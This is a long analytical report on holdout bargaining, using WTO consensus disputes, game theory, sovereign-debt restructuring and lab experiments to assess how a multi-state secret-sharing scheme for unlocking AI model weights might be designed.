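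WTO agreements limit, for example, how much governments can tax imports or subsidise farmers. Wolfe and Ungphakorn argue that if a government were outvoted on a rule that its parliament would never pass, it would not comply. Members could also prevent a vote by blocking the meeting's agenda. The United States once blocked an agenda for a different purpose, which kept Venezuela from getting a panel to examine American trade restrictions.

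Van den Bossche writes that members originally expected each other to object only when a vital national interest was at stake. But each member decides for itself which of its interests are vital.

### Equal vetoes, unequal power

*In the Shadow of Law or Power?* (Steinberg, 2002) argues that this formal equality hides very unequal bargaining. When states bargain within the rules, each has the same veto, so their deals benefit everyone by roughly similar amounts. But states can also use power from outside the rules, such as by threatening to close a large market. This gives their positions an "invisible" extra weight, and the resulting deals can leave weaker members worse off than before.

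Steinberg found that states launched the major rounds of trade negotiations through law-based bargaining but closed them through power-based bargaining, and that the binding rules were made at the close. Powerful states still had a reason to keep the consensus rule, because it helped produce information they could use in setting the agenda. For instance, they could learn from an objection what a weaker government wouldn't accept.

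In the earlier bargaining model, a large enough threat makes a veto worthless. Suppose the last key-holder could charge Canada $40 million, but Canada can credibly threaten trade measures that would cost the key-holder $100 million and Canada $10 million. The threat lowers the price by half the difference between those two costs, or $45 million, so the key-holder consents for nothing.

According to Wolfe and Ungphakorn, small countries usually block consensus in groups, while large ones can do it alone. African, Caribbean and Pacific governments still defend the consensus rule as protection for the smallest members. Wolfe and Ungphakorn call this naïve because a rich country can press a small one to drop its objection. But without the rule, the small country would have even less to bargain with.

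### India's price for a customs agreement

WTO ministers agreed on a package of measures in Bali in December 2013. One was the Trade Facilitation Agreement, which simplifies customs procedures. Another concerned food stocks that developing countries buy from farmers at official prices, as India does on a very large scale. WTO rules limit such support, but under a "peace clause" the other members promised not to legally challenge these programmes while all members looked for a permanent solution, which they aimed to find by 2017.

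The General Council, where all WTO members sit, had to adopt a protocol by 31 July 2014 to make the customs agreement part of WTO law. India refused to join the consensus, although it had no objection to the text. *India WTO* (2014), a briefing published by India's Parliament, says that developed countries had put all their effort into the customs agreement and neglected the rest of the package. According to Tax Management India, India wanted an assurance of a permanent solution on food stocks before it would join.

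The deadline passed without a protocol. According to Baker McKenzie (2014), the director-general, Roberto Azevêdo, said the dispute had paralysed negotiations in every area. The United States then negotiated directly with India, and the two announced an agreement in November. The General Council adopted it on 27 November. Business Standard's *WTO Trade Facilitation pact, food security signed* describes last-minute opposition from Argentina and Pakistan before the adoption.

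India got most of what it had asked for. The peace clause would last until members adopted a permanent solution, as Raja (2014) reported in *GC adopts decisions on TF, Food Security and post-Bali work program*. Members also moved the target date for that solution up from 2017 to the end of 2015, according to The Dollar Business' *WTO makes Trade Facilitation Agreement Facility operational*. They missed that date by years, and WTO's *Director-General urges members to turn engagement into results ahead of next Ministerial* (2026) mentions another session on food stocks planned for January 2027.

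India was a holdout in the sense that it blocked a customs agreement it didn't mind in order to gain something else. It also reasonably feared that once the agreement was in force, the countries that wanted it would have less reason to keep working on food stocks. A key-holder could be in the same position if Canada promised to provide its findings about power grids later. It might withhold its share of the key until Canada gave it something firmer than a promise.

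India tried again at the 2024 ministerial conference in Abu Dhabi. It blocked a plan for further talks on agriculture and demanded a decision on food stocks, but got nothing. Wolfe and Ungphakorn write that members were never going to agree to what India wanted. Blocking the plan also gave India little leverage, since the plan only set out what to discuss over the next two years.

### An appeal court without judges

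In a WTO dispute, a panel rules first and the losing side can appeal to the Appellate Body. A country can't veto a ruling against it, because since 1995 rulings take effect unless members agree by consensus to reject them. But members still appoint the Appellate Body's judges by ordinary consensus, so any one member can block an appointment. The United States began doing this under President Obama and continued under Presidents Trump and Biden. As the judges' terms ran out, the body lost its quorum in December 2019 and its last judge in November 2020.

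The United States complains that the judges created rights and obligations that members had never agreed to. In October 2026 it listed 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. On 24 November, Colombia proposed on behalf of 132 members to start filling the vacancies, and the United States blocked the proposal for the 102nd time, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). The actual number of sponsors is higher, because the European Union counts as one. In April 2025, when there were 130 sponsors, Van den Bossche put the real number at 157 of the 166 members.

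A country that loses a case can now appeal to a body that can't hear it, so the ruling never takes effect. The United States did this after panels ruled against tariffs it had defended on security grounds, and other countries have copied it. At the November meeting, Brazil asked for a panel on new American duties of 25% and 12.5%. If Brazil wins, the United States can appeal in the same way.

Some members have created a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement. Its participants agree in advance to let arbitrators hear appeals in disputes between them. They didn't need American consent because the WTO's dispute rules already allow arbitration. But the arrangement can't help Brazil in this case because the United States hasn't joined.

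### Was the United States bargaining?

In 2019 New Zealand's ambassador, David Walker, drafted a decision that responded to American complaints about dispute settlement, for instance by stating that the Appellate Body can't add to members' obligations. The United States rejected the draft, which is strange if, as Wolfe and Ungphakorn write, it wants to force a reform of dispute settlement.

In 2022 ministers set a 2024 deadline for reforming the system. Ungphakorn and Wolfe's *TIMELINE* (Trade β Blog, 2026) shows that the United States circulated a paper without proposals in July 2023. Members missed the deadline, and the blog reports no movement since December 2024. In October 2026 the United States objected even to the chair summarising members' views in the latest talks, according to the blog's *WTO REFORM* (2026).

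A holdout gets concessions only if it eventually makes a deal. The United States, however, benefits from blocking Appellate Body appointments, because the block lets it escape rulings on its tariffs. In the bargaining model, unlocking the weights would harm a state in this position, and if the harm is greater than anything the other states could offer, it will refuse every offer. That would explain why the United States has complained for years without naming terms.

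The United States may be blocking appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body because it wants a much bigger concession than anyone has offered. Its aims may also have changed, since three presidents have kept up the blockade, and perhaps no concession would now end it. Outsiders can't easily tell which is true, but after seven years without a working appeals court, the second explanation looks more likely.

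### India alone at Yaoundé

The most recent big refusal concerns the Investment Facilitation for Development Agreement, which would simplify procedures for foreign investors. A group of members negotiated it, and it would bind only those that join. By March 2026 it had 128 parties. Making it part of WTO law required a decision that members can take "exclusively by consensus", with no option to vote. India had blocked this in Abu Dhabi in 2024, and South Africa and Türkiye later supported it.

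At the ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, India was the only member still objecting. Kanth's *India blocks IFDA at MC14* (2026) reports that the African Group and the host country pleaded with India to give way. India refused on 28 March, and its commerce minister, Piyush Goyal, wrote that India had shown "the courage to stand alone". Goyal argued that members should first agree on legal safeguards for all agreements of this kind.

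The Lowy Institute's *What is India's game at the WTO?* (2026) offers two other motives. India wants to limit China's influence over investment, and China has strongly backed the agreement. India might also hope to trade its consent for a permanent solution on food stocks. The first motive would make India a sincere opponent, and the second would make it a holdout. India could well have both motives, and its government may not have decided what it would accept.

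Sources disagree about how isolated India was. Kanth counts about 130 supporters, while Geneva Watch (2026), a farm-trade newsletter, says 165 of the 166 members supported the decision. The higher figure probably includes members that had not joined the agreement but didn't object. Under the consensus rule, not objecting has the same effect as supporting the decision.

The parties kept pursuing the agreement despite India's refusal and issued a joint declaration at Yaoundé. *14th WTO Ministerial Conference Concluded in Yaoundé* (2026), from China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM), calls the declaration a significant step towards putting the agreement into practice. South Centre notes that the parties need consensus only to bring an agreement into the WTO's legal framework. They can still apply the rules to each other outside that framework.

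A separate agreement on electronic commerce is further along this route. After India and others blocked it in 2025, its supporters deposited it with the WTO's director-general. In October 2026 the United States criticised the director-general for accepting it and the EU defended the decision, according to Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is 'overloaded'* (2026). Country Guide's *WTO chair rules out reform deal at next major meeting, document shows* reported that the United States had complained less than a year earlier that the consensus rule was holding up such agreements.

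### No consensus on changing consensus

Members have discussed the consensus rule at length since the refusal in Abu Dhabi. In 2024 Singapore and eight others proposed "responsible consensus", under which members would promise to be flexible and consider the interests of the whole system. The African, Caribbean and Pacific governments answered that the existing rule was "non-negotiable". Türkiye asked how anyone would apply the new conditions.

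The United States supported Singapore's idea and suggested starting with procedural questions. Van den Bossche points out that the United States kept blocking a procedural step, the start of judges' appointments.

Members did not agree on reform at Yaoundé either. At meetings around the start of July 2026, most members rejected any change to consensus, according to Kanth's *Majority reject WTO reform proposals amid credibility concerns* (2026). Kanth also reported that in August Katsuro Nagai, the Japanese ambassador who leads the talks on decision-making, called them a discussion rather than a negotiation. Members are now aiming for some kind of result at the next ministerial conference in 2028. In October Petter Ølberg, the Norwegian ambassador who ran the reform talks until Yaoundé, said he was "not really" optimistic (Trade β Blog, *WTO members regroup in struggle to revive negotiations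 after long hiatus*, 2026).

Wolfe and Ungphakorn observe that almost every proposed solution to blocked consensus would itself need consensus. A member that benefits from its veto can therefore use it to block reforms that would weaken it, as under EU unanimity.

### When refusing paid off

The four refusals had very different results.

| Refusal | Demand | Payment | Duration | What the others could do alone |
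|---|---|---|---|---|
| India, customs agreement, 2014 | Assurance on food stocks | Open-ended peace clause and an earlier target date | About four months | Simplify their own customs, but not change WTO law |
| India, plan for farm talks, 2024 | A decision on food stocks | None | No substantive talks by November 2026 | Keep talking without an agreed plan |
| United States, Appellate Body | Limits on the judges, without clear terms | None that it accepted | Almost seven years without a quorum | Arbitrate appeals among themselves |
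| India, investment agreement, since 2024 | Safeguards first, and perhaps a deal on food stocks | None so far | More than two and a half years | Apply it among themselves outside WTO law |

India succeeded in 2014 when it asked for a small concession. The other members had already promised not to challenge its food programme, and they had much less to lose by extending that promise than by giving up the customs agreement. In 2024 India asked for a permanent change that many members opposed, and offered only a plan for talks in return. The parties to the investment agreement have less reason to concede, because they can get part of what they want without India.

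These are four of the best-known cases, so they can't show how often a member gains by refusing. As in the EU, a member that wins a concession quietly before a meeting never has to object. Long disputes are also easier to find than short ones.

### Why a missing share is harder to get around

Silence allows a decision under WTO consensus but blocks one in a custody scheme that requires every key share. Before Yaoundé, 38 WTO members had not joined the investment agreement, and 37 of them let the decision go forward just by not objecting. Under an n-of-n quorum, all 38 would have had to send a key share. Requests could fail under this rule even without a holdout. If each of nine governments had an independent 5% chance of not answering in time, because of an election or an overworked ministry, a 9-of-9 request would fail 37% of the time.

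A key-holder can also refuse more comfortably than a WTO member, because it can stall without saying anything. India had to object openly while African governments asked it to reconsider.

WTO members can sometimes find a legal way around a refusal. In 2021, about 70 of them agreed on new rules for regulating services and wrote the rules into their own lists of commitments, which doesn't require the consent of the whole membership. India and South Africa delayed this by raising objections, but arbitrators overruled an objection to how members had written the commitments. According to Third World Network, the EU is arguing more broadly that members are wrong to treat consensus as unanimity.

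A tribunal might rule that a state's silence counted as consent, or that the state had a duty to help, but neither ruling would produce the state's key share. If only five states were willing under a 6-of-9 quorum, the hardware would still be one share short. WTO members can use an investment agreement or an appeal procedure among themselves when others object, but the five willing states couldn't use the model this way. They would have to find or build another one. A pivotal key-holder is therefore in a stronger position than most WTO members that object.

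Steinberg's point about unequal power applies to key-holders too, but the American case may be a closer parallel. A key-holder with excellent AI models of its own might prefer the joint model to stay locked, because the lock would hurt its partners more than itself, and offering it money or access would then achieve little.

As with the guarantee for the EU's loan to Ukraine, the Appellate Body blockage relied on a second decision that needed everyone's consent, in this case the appointment of its members. If all nine key-holders had to agree on who inspects the data centres, a state that disliked how the others used the model could refuse to replace inspectors as their terms ended. After a few years, the others might have enough key shares to use the model but no approved data centre to run it in.

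## Surplus shares: more key-holders than the quorum needs

The EU and WTO rules described so far let a single member block a decision because they require everyone's agreement. The designers of a custody scheme can instead set the quorum below the number of key-holders. A quorum of six among nine key-holders leaves three surplus shares, so if one state asks for too much, the requester may go to another key-holder.

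### What one substitute does to the price

In the earlier example, the last key-holder could charge Canada $40 million because running the model was worth $80 million and no other state could complete the quorum. Suppose a second state is also willing to provide the missing share, and neither state loses anything by consenting. If the first asks for $40 million, the second can ask for $39 million. The first would rather have $38 million than nothing, so it lowers its price in turn. The two keep undercutting each other until the price is close to zero, although Canada needs the missing share as much as before.

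The price doesn't fall as far if consenting would cost the substitute something. If the second government expects $15 million worth of trouble at home, it won't accept less than that, and the first can charge just under that amount. This matters more when Canada has to buy several consents. Suppose it needs five. Consenting would cost five of the states nothing, but the next cheapest state would want $15 million. Each of the five can then hold out for almost $15 million, and together they would take nearly $75 million of the $80 million, despite the surplus shares.

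A state that refuses at any price cannot substitute for a holdout. Under 6-of-9, states with genuine objections can use up all three surplus shares before bargaining starts, which is why the chance of being pivotal depended so much on how many states were willing.

### The core and the Shapley value

Game theory has two standard ways to divide a joint gain, and they give different results for surplus shares. To compare them, suppose the requester is Norway, which holds no share. Unlocking is worth V to Norway and zero to each of the nine key-holders. A group of states produces V if it includes Norway and at least m key-holders, and nothing otherwise.

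The core is the set of divisions that no group of players could improve on by making its own deal. Under 9-of-9, the ten states can produce something only if all of them take part, so no smaller group could gain by making its own deal. Norway could keep all of V or pay all of it to Japan, and both divisions would be in the core.

Suppose Norway agrees to pay Japan $5 million under an 8-of-9 quorum. Norway and the other eight key-holders could unlock the model without Japan and share the $5 million among themselves, so any division that pays Japan is outside the core. The same argument applies to each of the other key-holders, so Norway keeps everything. The result is the same under 6-of-9, because one surplus share is enough to produce it.

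The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, pays each player the average amount it adds when the players join in random order. Imagine the ten states entering a room one at a time. The state whose arrival first makes unlocking possible gets credit for V. Norway gets the credit if at least m key-holders are there before it. The number there before it is equally likely to be anything from zero to nine, so there are ten cases:

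- Under 9-of-9, Norway gets the credit only if all nine are there, which is one case in ten.
- Under 8-of-9, eight or nine will do, which makes two cases.
- Under 6-of-9, six, seven, eight or nine will do, which makes four.

In general, the requester's share is (n − m + 1)/(n + 1). The numerator is the size of the blocking group. The key-holders divide the rest equally.

| Quorum | Requester's share in the core | Requester's Shapley value | Each key-holder's Shapley value |
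|---|---|---|---|
| 9-of-9 | Anything from 0 to 100% | 10% | 10% |
| 8-of-9 | 100% | 20% | 8.9% |
| 6-of-9 | 100% | 40% | 6.7% |

If V is $80 million and the quorum is 6-of-9, Norway keeps the full $80 million in the core but only $32 million under the Shapley value. In the core, the key-holders compete, and Norway can play them off against each other because each would accept a trivial payment rather than be left out. The Shapley value averages over every possible group, including those in which a particular share is indispensable, so a key-holder gets credit for power that it has only when others stay away. The Shapley value seems a better guide if the key-holders refuse to undercut each other, perhaps because they are allies or think it fair that everyone should get something.

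*Voting And Vetoing* (Winter, 1994) models committee negotiations step by step and reaches the same result as the core. In every equilibrium, members without a veto earn nothing. Here Norway has a veto because nothing happens without its request. Key-holders lose their vetoes as soon as there is a surplus share.

### Blocs of holdouts

Key-holders can regain a veto by acting together. Suppose four of the nine agree to consent only as a group. Under 6-of-9, Norway now needs the bloc and any two of the other five. In the core, those five still get nothing, but Norway is no longer guaranteed all of V, because the bloc can ask for any amount up to V. An equal split between Norway and the bloc would give each V/2.

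The Shapley value now divides the credit among seven players: Norway, the bloc and five separate states. Norway gets the credit if the bloc and at least two others arrive before it. If j of the other six players arrive before Norway, j must be at least three, and the bloc is among them with probability j/6. Averaging over the seven equally likely values of j gives Norway (3 + 4 + 5 + 6)/42, or 43%. The bloc also gets 43%, which is 10.7% for each member instead of 6.7%. Norway does slightly better than before, and both gains come from the five outsiders, who drop to about 3% each.

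A bloc of exactly four is fragile. Suppose it demands $40 million, or $10 million per member. Norway has five consents from outside the bloc and needs only one more, so it can offer one member $11 million to break ranks. A bloc of five could lose a member and still block, so blocs want spare members just as requesters want spare shares.

Some blocs would exist from the start. Forethought's plan suggests that a small group of democracies form a coalition before negotiating with the United States, so that they have more bargaining power and can better check American power. If four of them kept acting together after the project began, they could also block any unlocking.

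### Paying for more than six consents

So far, Norway has had no rival. But another state might pay to keep the weights locked, for instance because its spies rely on the software flaws that Norway wants to find. *Buying Supermajorities* (Groseclose and Snyder, 1996) analyses this problem for legislatures. In the paper's model, two buyers compete for votes, and the losing buyer always gets a last chance to lure away members of the other's coalition. Buying more votes than a proposal needs can then be cheaper than buying just enough.

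Suppose the rival would spend up to $10 million, key-holders side with whoever pays them more, and any key-holder Norway doesn't pay refuses. If Norway pays six states, the rival has to win over only one, so Norway must pay each of the six $10 million. If Norway pays seven, the rival has to win over two and can offer them only $5 million each.

| Consents Norway pays for | States the rival must win over | Norway's payment to each | Total |
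|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | $10 million | $60 million |
| 7 | 2 | $5 million | $35 million |
| 8 | 3 | $3.3 million | $26.7 million |
| 9 | 4 | $2.5 million | $22.5 million |

Paying all nine states costs Norway less than half as much as paying six. Under a 9-of-9 quorum, it would have to pay each state $10 million, and the $90 million total is more than the model is worth to it.

Banks (2000), in *Buying Supermajorities in Finite Legislatures*, showed that one of the theory's conditions was wrong. Groseclose and Snyder (2000), in *Vote Buying, Supermajorities, and Flooded Coalitions*, acknowledged the error and corrected it by adding an assumption. The arithmetic above doesn't depend on that condition, but it does require that the key-holders can change their minds after Norway has made its offers, because the rival can't win over key-holders who have already sent in their shares.

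Extra consents are also useful without a rival, because promises can fall through, as Hungary's did. If each promised consent has an independent 5% chance of failing before the data centre is ready, six promises yield six consents 74% of the time, while seven yield at least six 96% of the time. The extra promise also leaves a state with less to gain from raising a new grievance in the meantime.

### Majority rule in the laboratory

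In *Decision costs in legislative bargaining*, Miller and Vanberg compared majority rule with unanimity by asking 48 Oxford students, in groups of three, to divide £20 per group. Each student proposed a division, everyone voted on all three proposals, and the computer picked one proposal at random to count. If that proposal failed, the money shrank by 10% and the group tried again. A proposal needed two votes in half of the sessions and all three in the other half.

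First-round proposals passed 87% of the time under majority rule and 70% under unanimity. Part of the gap arises because three people are less likely to agree than two, but the students also refused low offers more often under unanimity. When offered about 30% of the money, which theory says they should accept, they refused 64% of the time under unanimity and 48% under majority rule. For better offers, the voting rule made no difference. Miller and Vanberg's explanation for the extra refusals is that under unanimity the next proposal has to include everyone, whereas a student who refuses under majority rule risks getting nothing from it.

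The two rules also divided the money differently. Under unanimity, 99% of proposers asked for 31% to 40%, so everyone got close to a third. Under majority rule, 78% of proposals in the last ten periods gave one student nothing. When a proposal left someone out, the student whose vote the proposer needed got 42% on average. In the core, that student would have got almost nothing if the proposer had been irreplaceable, as Norway is. But any student could become the next proposer, so the result doesn't directly test the core.

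Groups of nine states might behave differently from groups of three students. Miller and Vanberg (2014), in *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining*, repeated the experiment with groups of three and seven and halved the money after each failure to agree.

| Group | First-round proposals passed under majority rule | Passed under unanimity |
|---|---|---|
| Three students | 88% | 74% |
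| Seven students | 75% | 67% |

Larger groups were slower under both rules. Unanimity did no more damage in larger groups than in smaller ones, though the researchers had expected it to. In groups of seven, a quarter of the proposals failed even with three votes to spare. The researchers attribute this partly to proposers asking for more, relative to an equal share, when the group was larger. Surplus key shares won't get a request approved if the requester offers too little.

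Talking before the vote doesn't remove the difference. In *Legislative bargaining with costly communication*, players still talked longer under unanimity, even though every second of discussion raised the risk that the game would end before anyone could make a proposal.

A custody scheme might also give just one state a veto. Kagel, Sung and Winter (2010), in *Veto power in committees*, found that committees with one veto player took longer to decide than those without, and that players without a veto were much more willing to compromise than those with one. The veto was most valuable to a player who could also write the proposal. Sung (2007), in *Dissertation abstract*, suggests limiting veto players' right to make proposals, for example by not letting them chair the committee. In a custody scheme, the requester or a neutral secretariat could write each request, so that a state with a veto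 could only accept or reject it.

In these experiments, students who lose out under majority rule earn less money, but a key-holder that loses out gets no concession and still bears its part of the risk if the weights leak. Governments may therefore resist a low quorum more than the experimental payoffs suggest.

### Bondholders who buy a veto

Governments that can't repay their debts have dealt with holdouts for decades. They typically ask bondholders to exchange their bonds for new ones worth less. A bondholder that refuses may hope to be paid in full once the others accept. International bonds now usually contain collective action clauses, which let a large majority of bondholders, often 75% by value, impose the new terms on the rest.

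In 2005, holders of about 24% of Argentina's defaulted debt turned down its offer, and most of those bonds had no such clause for payment terms. When Argentina restructured newer bonds with clauses in 2020, holders of about 94% accepted, and the clauses raised the share exchanged to 99%. In Greece's 2012 restructuring, holders of about 3% of the debt by value stayed out, and Greece paid them in full. These figures don't isolate the effect of the clauses, because the governments also offered very different terms. Argentina asked creditors to give up much more in 2005 than in 2020.

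The clauses are weak when bondholders vote separately on each issue, as some did in Greece. The Greek parliament inserted a clause into the bonds issued under Greek law, and their holders voted as one group. Holders of Greece's English-law bonds voted issue by issue, and the exchange failed in about half of these votes. An investor who owns slightly more than 25% of an issue can block an exchange that needs 75% approval. For a $100 million issue trading at 20 cents on the dollar, that stake costs little more than $5 million. Newer clauses let a government count the votes of all its bondholders together, which makes a veto far more expensive to buy.

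A custody scheme could have the same weakness if each version of the model had a different group of key-holders. A holdout would then need influence over only the group that guards the version Norway wants.

States can't buy key shares on a market, but a holdout could pay other key-holders to refuse. It needs three partners to block a 6-of-9 quorum. If the key-holders compete as the core assumes, each expects almost nothing for its consent, and so might sell its refusal cheaply. A holdout that hoped to get $40 million from Norway could promise three others $5 million each and keep $25 million. Norway would then have to outbid the holdout for only one of the three to restore the quorum.

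Once six of the nine key-holders have sent in their shares, the model unlocks without any action by the other three, so no court has to enforce the decision against them. Under a collective action clause, by contrast, judges may have to enforce the new terms against bondholders who object.

### Lost shares and withheld shares

Surplus shares also protect against accidental loss, which is a separate problem from a key-holder withholding a share for ransom. The cryptologists' 2025 election, for example, failed because a key-holder lost a share, without any bargaining.

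The cryptologists' association required the shares of all three trustees so that no two could collude to determine the result or read individual votes, according to its announcement, forwarded in Gutmann (2025), *When your security is too secure*. heise online's *WTF* describes the later move to 2-of-3 as slightly weakening the system. The association also promised a clear procedure for looking after keys. On Schneier's blog, a reader asked whether any two trustees could now collude. Another replied that they could and proposed 3-of-5, which would survive two lost shares and still require three trustees to collude.

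If loss is the only worry, each state can store a backup copy of its share in another vault, and the quorum can stay at 9-of-9. A thief would have more places to look, but collusion would be no easier. Backups don't protect against ransom, because the same government controls both copies. Protecting against ransom requires a spare share held by another government that makes its own decisions.

Surplus shares protect very well against independent accidents. If each state has a 1% chance of losing its share in a given year, a 9-of-9 scheme has an 8.6% chance of becoming unusable that year. The chance falls to 0.3% for 8-of-9 and about one in 800,000 for 6-of-9. Surplus shares are less effective against ransom because refusals aren't independent. States can agree to refuse together, and one state's success may encourage the next.

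An accident can also create an opportunity for ransom. Suppose Japan loses its share under 8-of-9. Each of the other eight now has a veto. If nobody kept a copy of the whole key, all eight must help to give Japan a new share, and any of them could charge for helping.

A government could also withhold its share and claim to have lost it. Regular drills would make this harder. If every key-holder had to help decrypt a harmless test file each month, a state making this claim would have to explain how it lost a share it had recently used.

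### What a lower quorum gives away

Lowering the quorum makes it easier to unlock the weights for a bad purpose. One honest government can stop the others under 9-of-9, but it takes four under 6-of-9. With a quorum of four or fewer, two separate groups could each unlock the weights without asking the other.

Surplus shares also make theft easier. Suppose a spy agency has a 10% chance of stealing any given share, and its attempts succeed or fail independently. Its chance of stealing enough shares is one in a billion under 9-of-9, about one in 12 million under 8-of-9 and about one in 16,000 under 6-of-9. The actual chances are higher if the states all keep their shares in the same type of device, because one flaw could expose all nine, whatever the quorum.

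The project could add key-holders instead of lowering the quorum. Under 9-of-12, nine states still have to collude to misuse the model, and a holdout needs three partners to block a request, as under 6-of-9. But Norway has to find nine willing states instead of six, and the existing members have to accept three more governments.

Large states may reject any rule that lets the others go ahead without them. *Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), from a series on chips that enforce agreed rules, discusses a similar choice between requiring a supermajority and giving each major power a veto. Aarne and Petrie point out that a supermajority could collude against a single state, for example to make a leading AI developer share its technology. Major states would therefore probably insist on a veto. Smaller powers might prefer the supermajority because it limits the strongest state, and a government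 that doesn't know whether it will be in the majority might accept it too.

Shares can provide such a veto. The United States could hold four of twelve shares, the other eight founders one each, and the quorum could be nine. Unlocking would take the United States and any five of the others. The United States still could not unlock the model alone, which was the purpose of Forethought's proposal. The surplus shares would protect Norway from every key-holder except the United States. In the core, Norway and the United States would divide V, with half going to the United States if they split it equally.

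### Issuing new shares without the holdout

Besides bypassing a holdout once, six willing key-holders can issue new shares of the same key and leave the holdout with a useless share.

The earlier key-splitting example shows how two states can exclude a third. Three states held the shares 8, 0 and 3 of the secret 5. The shares lay on the line 5 + 3x modulo 11, where x is the state's number, and any two states could recover the secret. To exclude state 2, states 1 and 3 pick a random number that state 2 doesn't know, say 4, and each adds 4x to its share. State 1's share becomes 8 + 4 = 12, which is 1 modulo 11. State 3's becomes 3 + 12 = 15, which is 4. The new shares lie on the line 5 + 7x, which still gives 5 at x = 0 because 4x is 0 there. State 2's old share isn't on the new line, so if state 2 combined it with state 1's new share, the two would calculate a secret of 2 instead of 5.

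Neither state learns the secret in the process. Under 6-of-9, the six do the same with a random degree-five curve that passes through zero. They should also delete their old shares, because any five who kept theirs could still rebuild the key with the holdout.

Excluding a state uses up a surplus share. The rule becomes 6-of-8, so blocking an unlocking now takes only three states instead of four. The six can avoid this by creating a share for a new member.

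Reissuing doesn't help when Norway needs it most, because five willing states are too few to issue new shares, just as they are too few to unlock the weights. They can only use it to punish a holdout later. A state that takes $40 million from Norway today may lose its share the next time six others agree on something. This risk should make key-holders more careful, although a clever holdout would also demand a promise that it could keep its share.

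The six can just as easily exclude a state that refused because it thought a request was dangerous. They can also repeat the procedure. Suppose the quorum is always two-thirds of the current members, rounded up. Six of nine states exclude three. Four of those six then exclude two, three of the remaining four exclude one, and two of the last three exclude the third. Two states now control a model that nine paid for, and each exclusion had the required majority. States that foresee this have a reason to refuse the first exclusion, but they may not know which of them would be excluded next.

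A treaty could require eight consents for a reissue, or a tribunal's finding that the excluded state had demanded payment. Under Forethought's draft, amending the treaty takes two-thirds of the votes, so the United States could formally block such a change. But six states that hold their shares directly can compute new ones even if the treaty forbids it. To prevent this, the project would have to lock the shares inside hardware that can't create new ones without the extra consents. Then any two states could hold out over replacing a lost share. Aarne and Petrie add that, in their own scheme, it's hard to write limits on future rules with enough technical precision to stop a majority from disadvantaging particular states.

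## Deadlines and default outcomes

Surplus shares don't help a requester that has only five willing states under a 6-of-9 rule, but a deadline might, depending on what happens when it expires. If key-holders had to answer within 30 days, a holdout couldn't stall until Canada grew desperate. But if the weights stay locked when the 30 days run out, the holdout has lost nothing, Canada still needs the same share, and the two can resume talks the next day. India, for example, let the WTO's 31 July 2014 deadline for its customs agreement pass and got most of what it wanted that November.

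A deadline affects the bargaining only if missing it changes what each side has. The founders of a custody scheme therefore have to choose a default outcome, which is what happens to the weights if the states don't agree in time.

### Agreements in the last seconds

*The Deadline Effect in Bargaining* (Roth, Murnighan and Schoumaker, 1988) reviews experiments in which pairs of people had about ten minutes to divide a set of lottery tickets and got nothing if they failed to agree. More than two-fifths of the agreements came in the last 30 seconds, and about half of those came in the last five seconds.

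Lawsuits follow a similar pattern. *Bargaining under a deadline* (Gneezy, Haruvy and Roth, 2003) cites a sample of civil cases in which 70% settled in the last 30 days before the trial and 13% on the day itself. Both the students and the litigants knew what would happen if they missed the deadline. The students would get nothing, and a judge would decide the litigants' cases.

Gneezy and colleagues also tested whether a deadline changes the terms. Each pair of players had 25 tokens, worth five cents apiece. One player, the proposer, offered some of them to the other. If the responder refused, the proposer had to raise the offer or end the game with nothing for either player.

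In theory, a responder who faces no deadline can keep refusing until the offer reaches 24 tokens, because the proposer would always rather raise the offer than end up with nothing. A deadline shifts the advantage to the proposer, who can offer a single token at the last second, when the responder has no time to refuse it and get a better offer.

| Condition | Responder's tokens in theory | Average accepted offer | Games without agreement |
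|---|---|---|---|
| No deadline | 24 | 13.3 | 13% |
| Three minutes | 1 | 11.5 | 20% |
| One minute | 1 | 10.5 | 22% |

The deadline moved the price in the predicted direction, but only by two or three tokens. Most people settled near an equal split under all three conditions, as they usually do in games of this kind. The deadline also made failures more common.

The deadline had more effect in another version of the game, where the proposer could give up on one responder and turn to a second. The average accepted offer was 10.6 tokens without a deadline and 8.5 with a three-minute deadline. In the last five games, when the players had experience, it fell to 7.1. A requester with both a deadline and a surplus share should likewise get better terms than one with only a deadline.

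Canada benefits from a deadline only if it can make the last offer. Suppose the deadline is midnight and the Canadian cabinet can't meet before morning. If the last key-holder can demand $40 million at 11 p.m., the key-holder makes the last offer instead. A government that needs its parliament's approval for new terms has to make its final move early. This constraint is a disadvantage near a deadline, though it can be an advantage at other stages of bargaining.

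### Why deadlines sometimes cause breakdown

If both sides want to make the last offer, they may wait too long. In a model by Ching-to Albert Ma and Michael Manove (1993), offers take an unpredictable time to arrive. Negotiators hold back at first, then either settle close to the deadline or miss it.

Public commitments can also cause delay. Gneezy and colleagues describe a model by Chaim Fershtman and Daniel Seidmann (1993) in which a negotiator who rejects an offer can't accept a worse one later, so the parties delay agreement until the deadline. Ministers often face this constraint, because they would find it hard to accept $20 million after telling voters that $30 million was an insult.

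In theory, secret deadlines are worse than known ones. Suppose Canada needs the weights by June, the key-holder needs a deal by September, and neither knows the other's date. A reasonable offer would suggest that the side making it was running out of time, so the other side would refuse it and wait. In equilibrium, both sides wait until June, when Canada concedes everything because its deadline comes first. A common deadline in the custody agreement wouldn't remove Canada's secret one, but it could end the talks before the secret one arrived.

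Very short deadlines can make negotiators much more likely to fail to agree. In an experiment at a Turkish university, pairs of students bargained over a salary budget. One student in each pair had done better in a quiz and could point to a precedent for getting two-thirds of the money, while the other could argue for half. With ten minutes to bargain, 4.5% of pairs failed to agree, compared with 31.4% with 90 seconds and 38.1% with 45 seconds. Even the pairs with 45 seconds had time to exchange several offers. Time pressure raised the failure rate more when the first proposals were far apart.

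Governments would need deadlines of weeks rather than minutes. If a deadline is too short, a legislature would have no time to consider a request, and a disagreement that the states could have resolved might end in a refusal. Too long a deadline would let the states keep bargaining while the model loses perhaps a sixth of its value each month. That loss may speed up agreement a little, because people in experiments tend to agree earlier when the sum they are dividing shrinks with each round.

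### How the default sets the price

Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, analysed how much an official can get voters to approve when their only alternative is a fixed fallback. Suppose a school board wants the largest possible budget, and the deciding voter wants $100 million. The voter equally dislikes budgets that are too large or too small by the same amount. The board makes one proposal. If the voters reject it, the budget reverts to an amount set by law.

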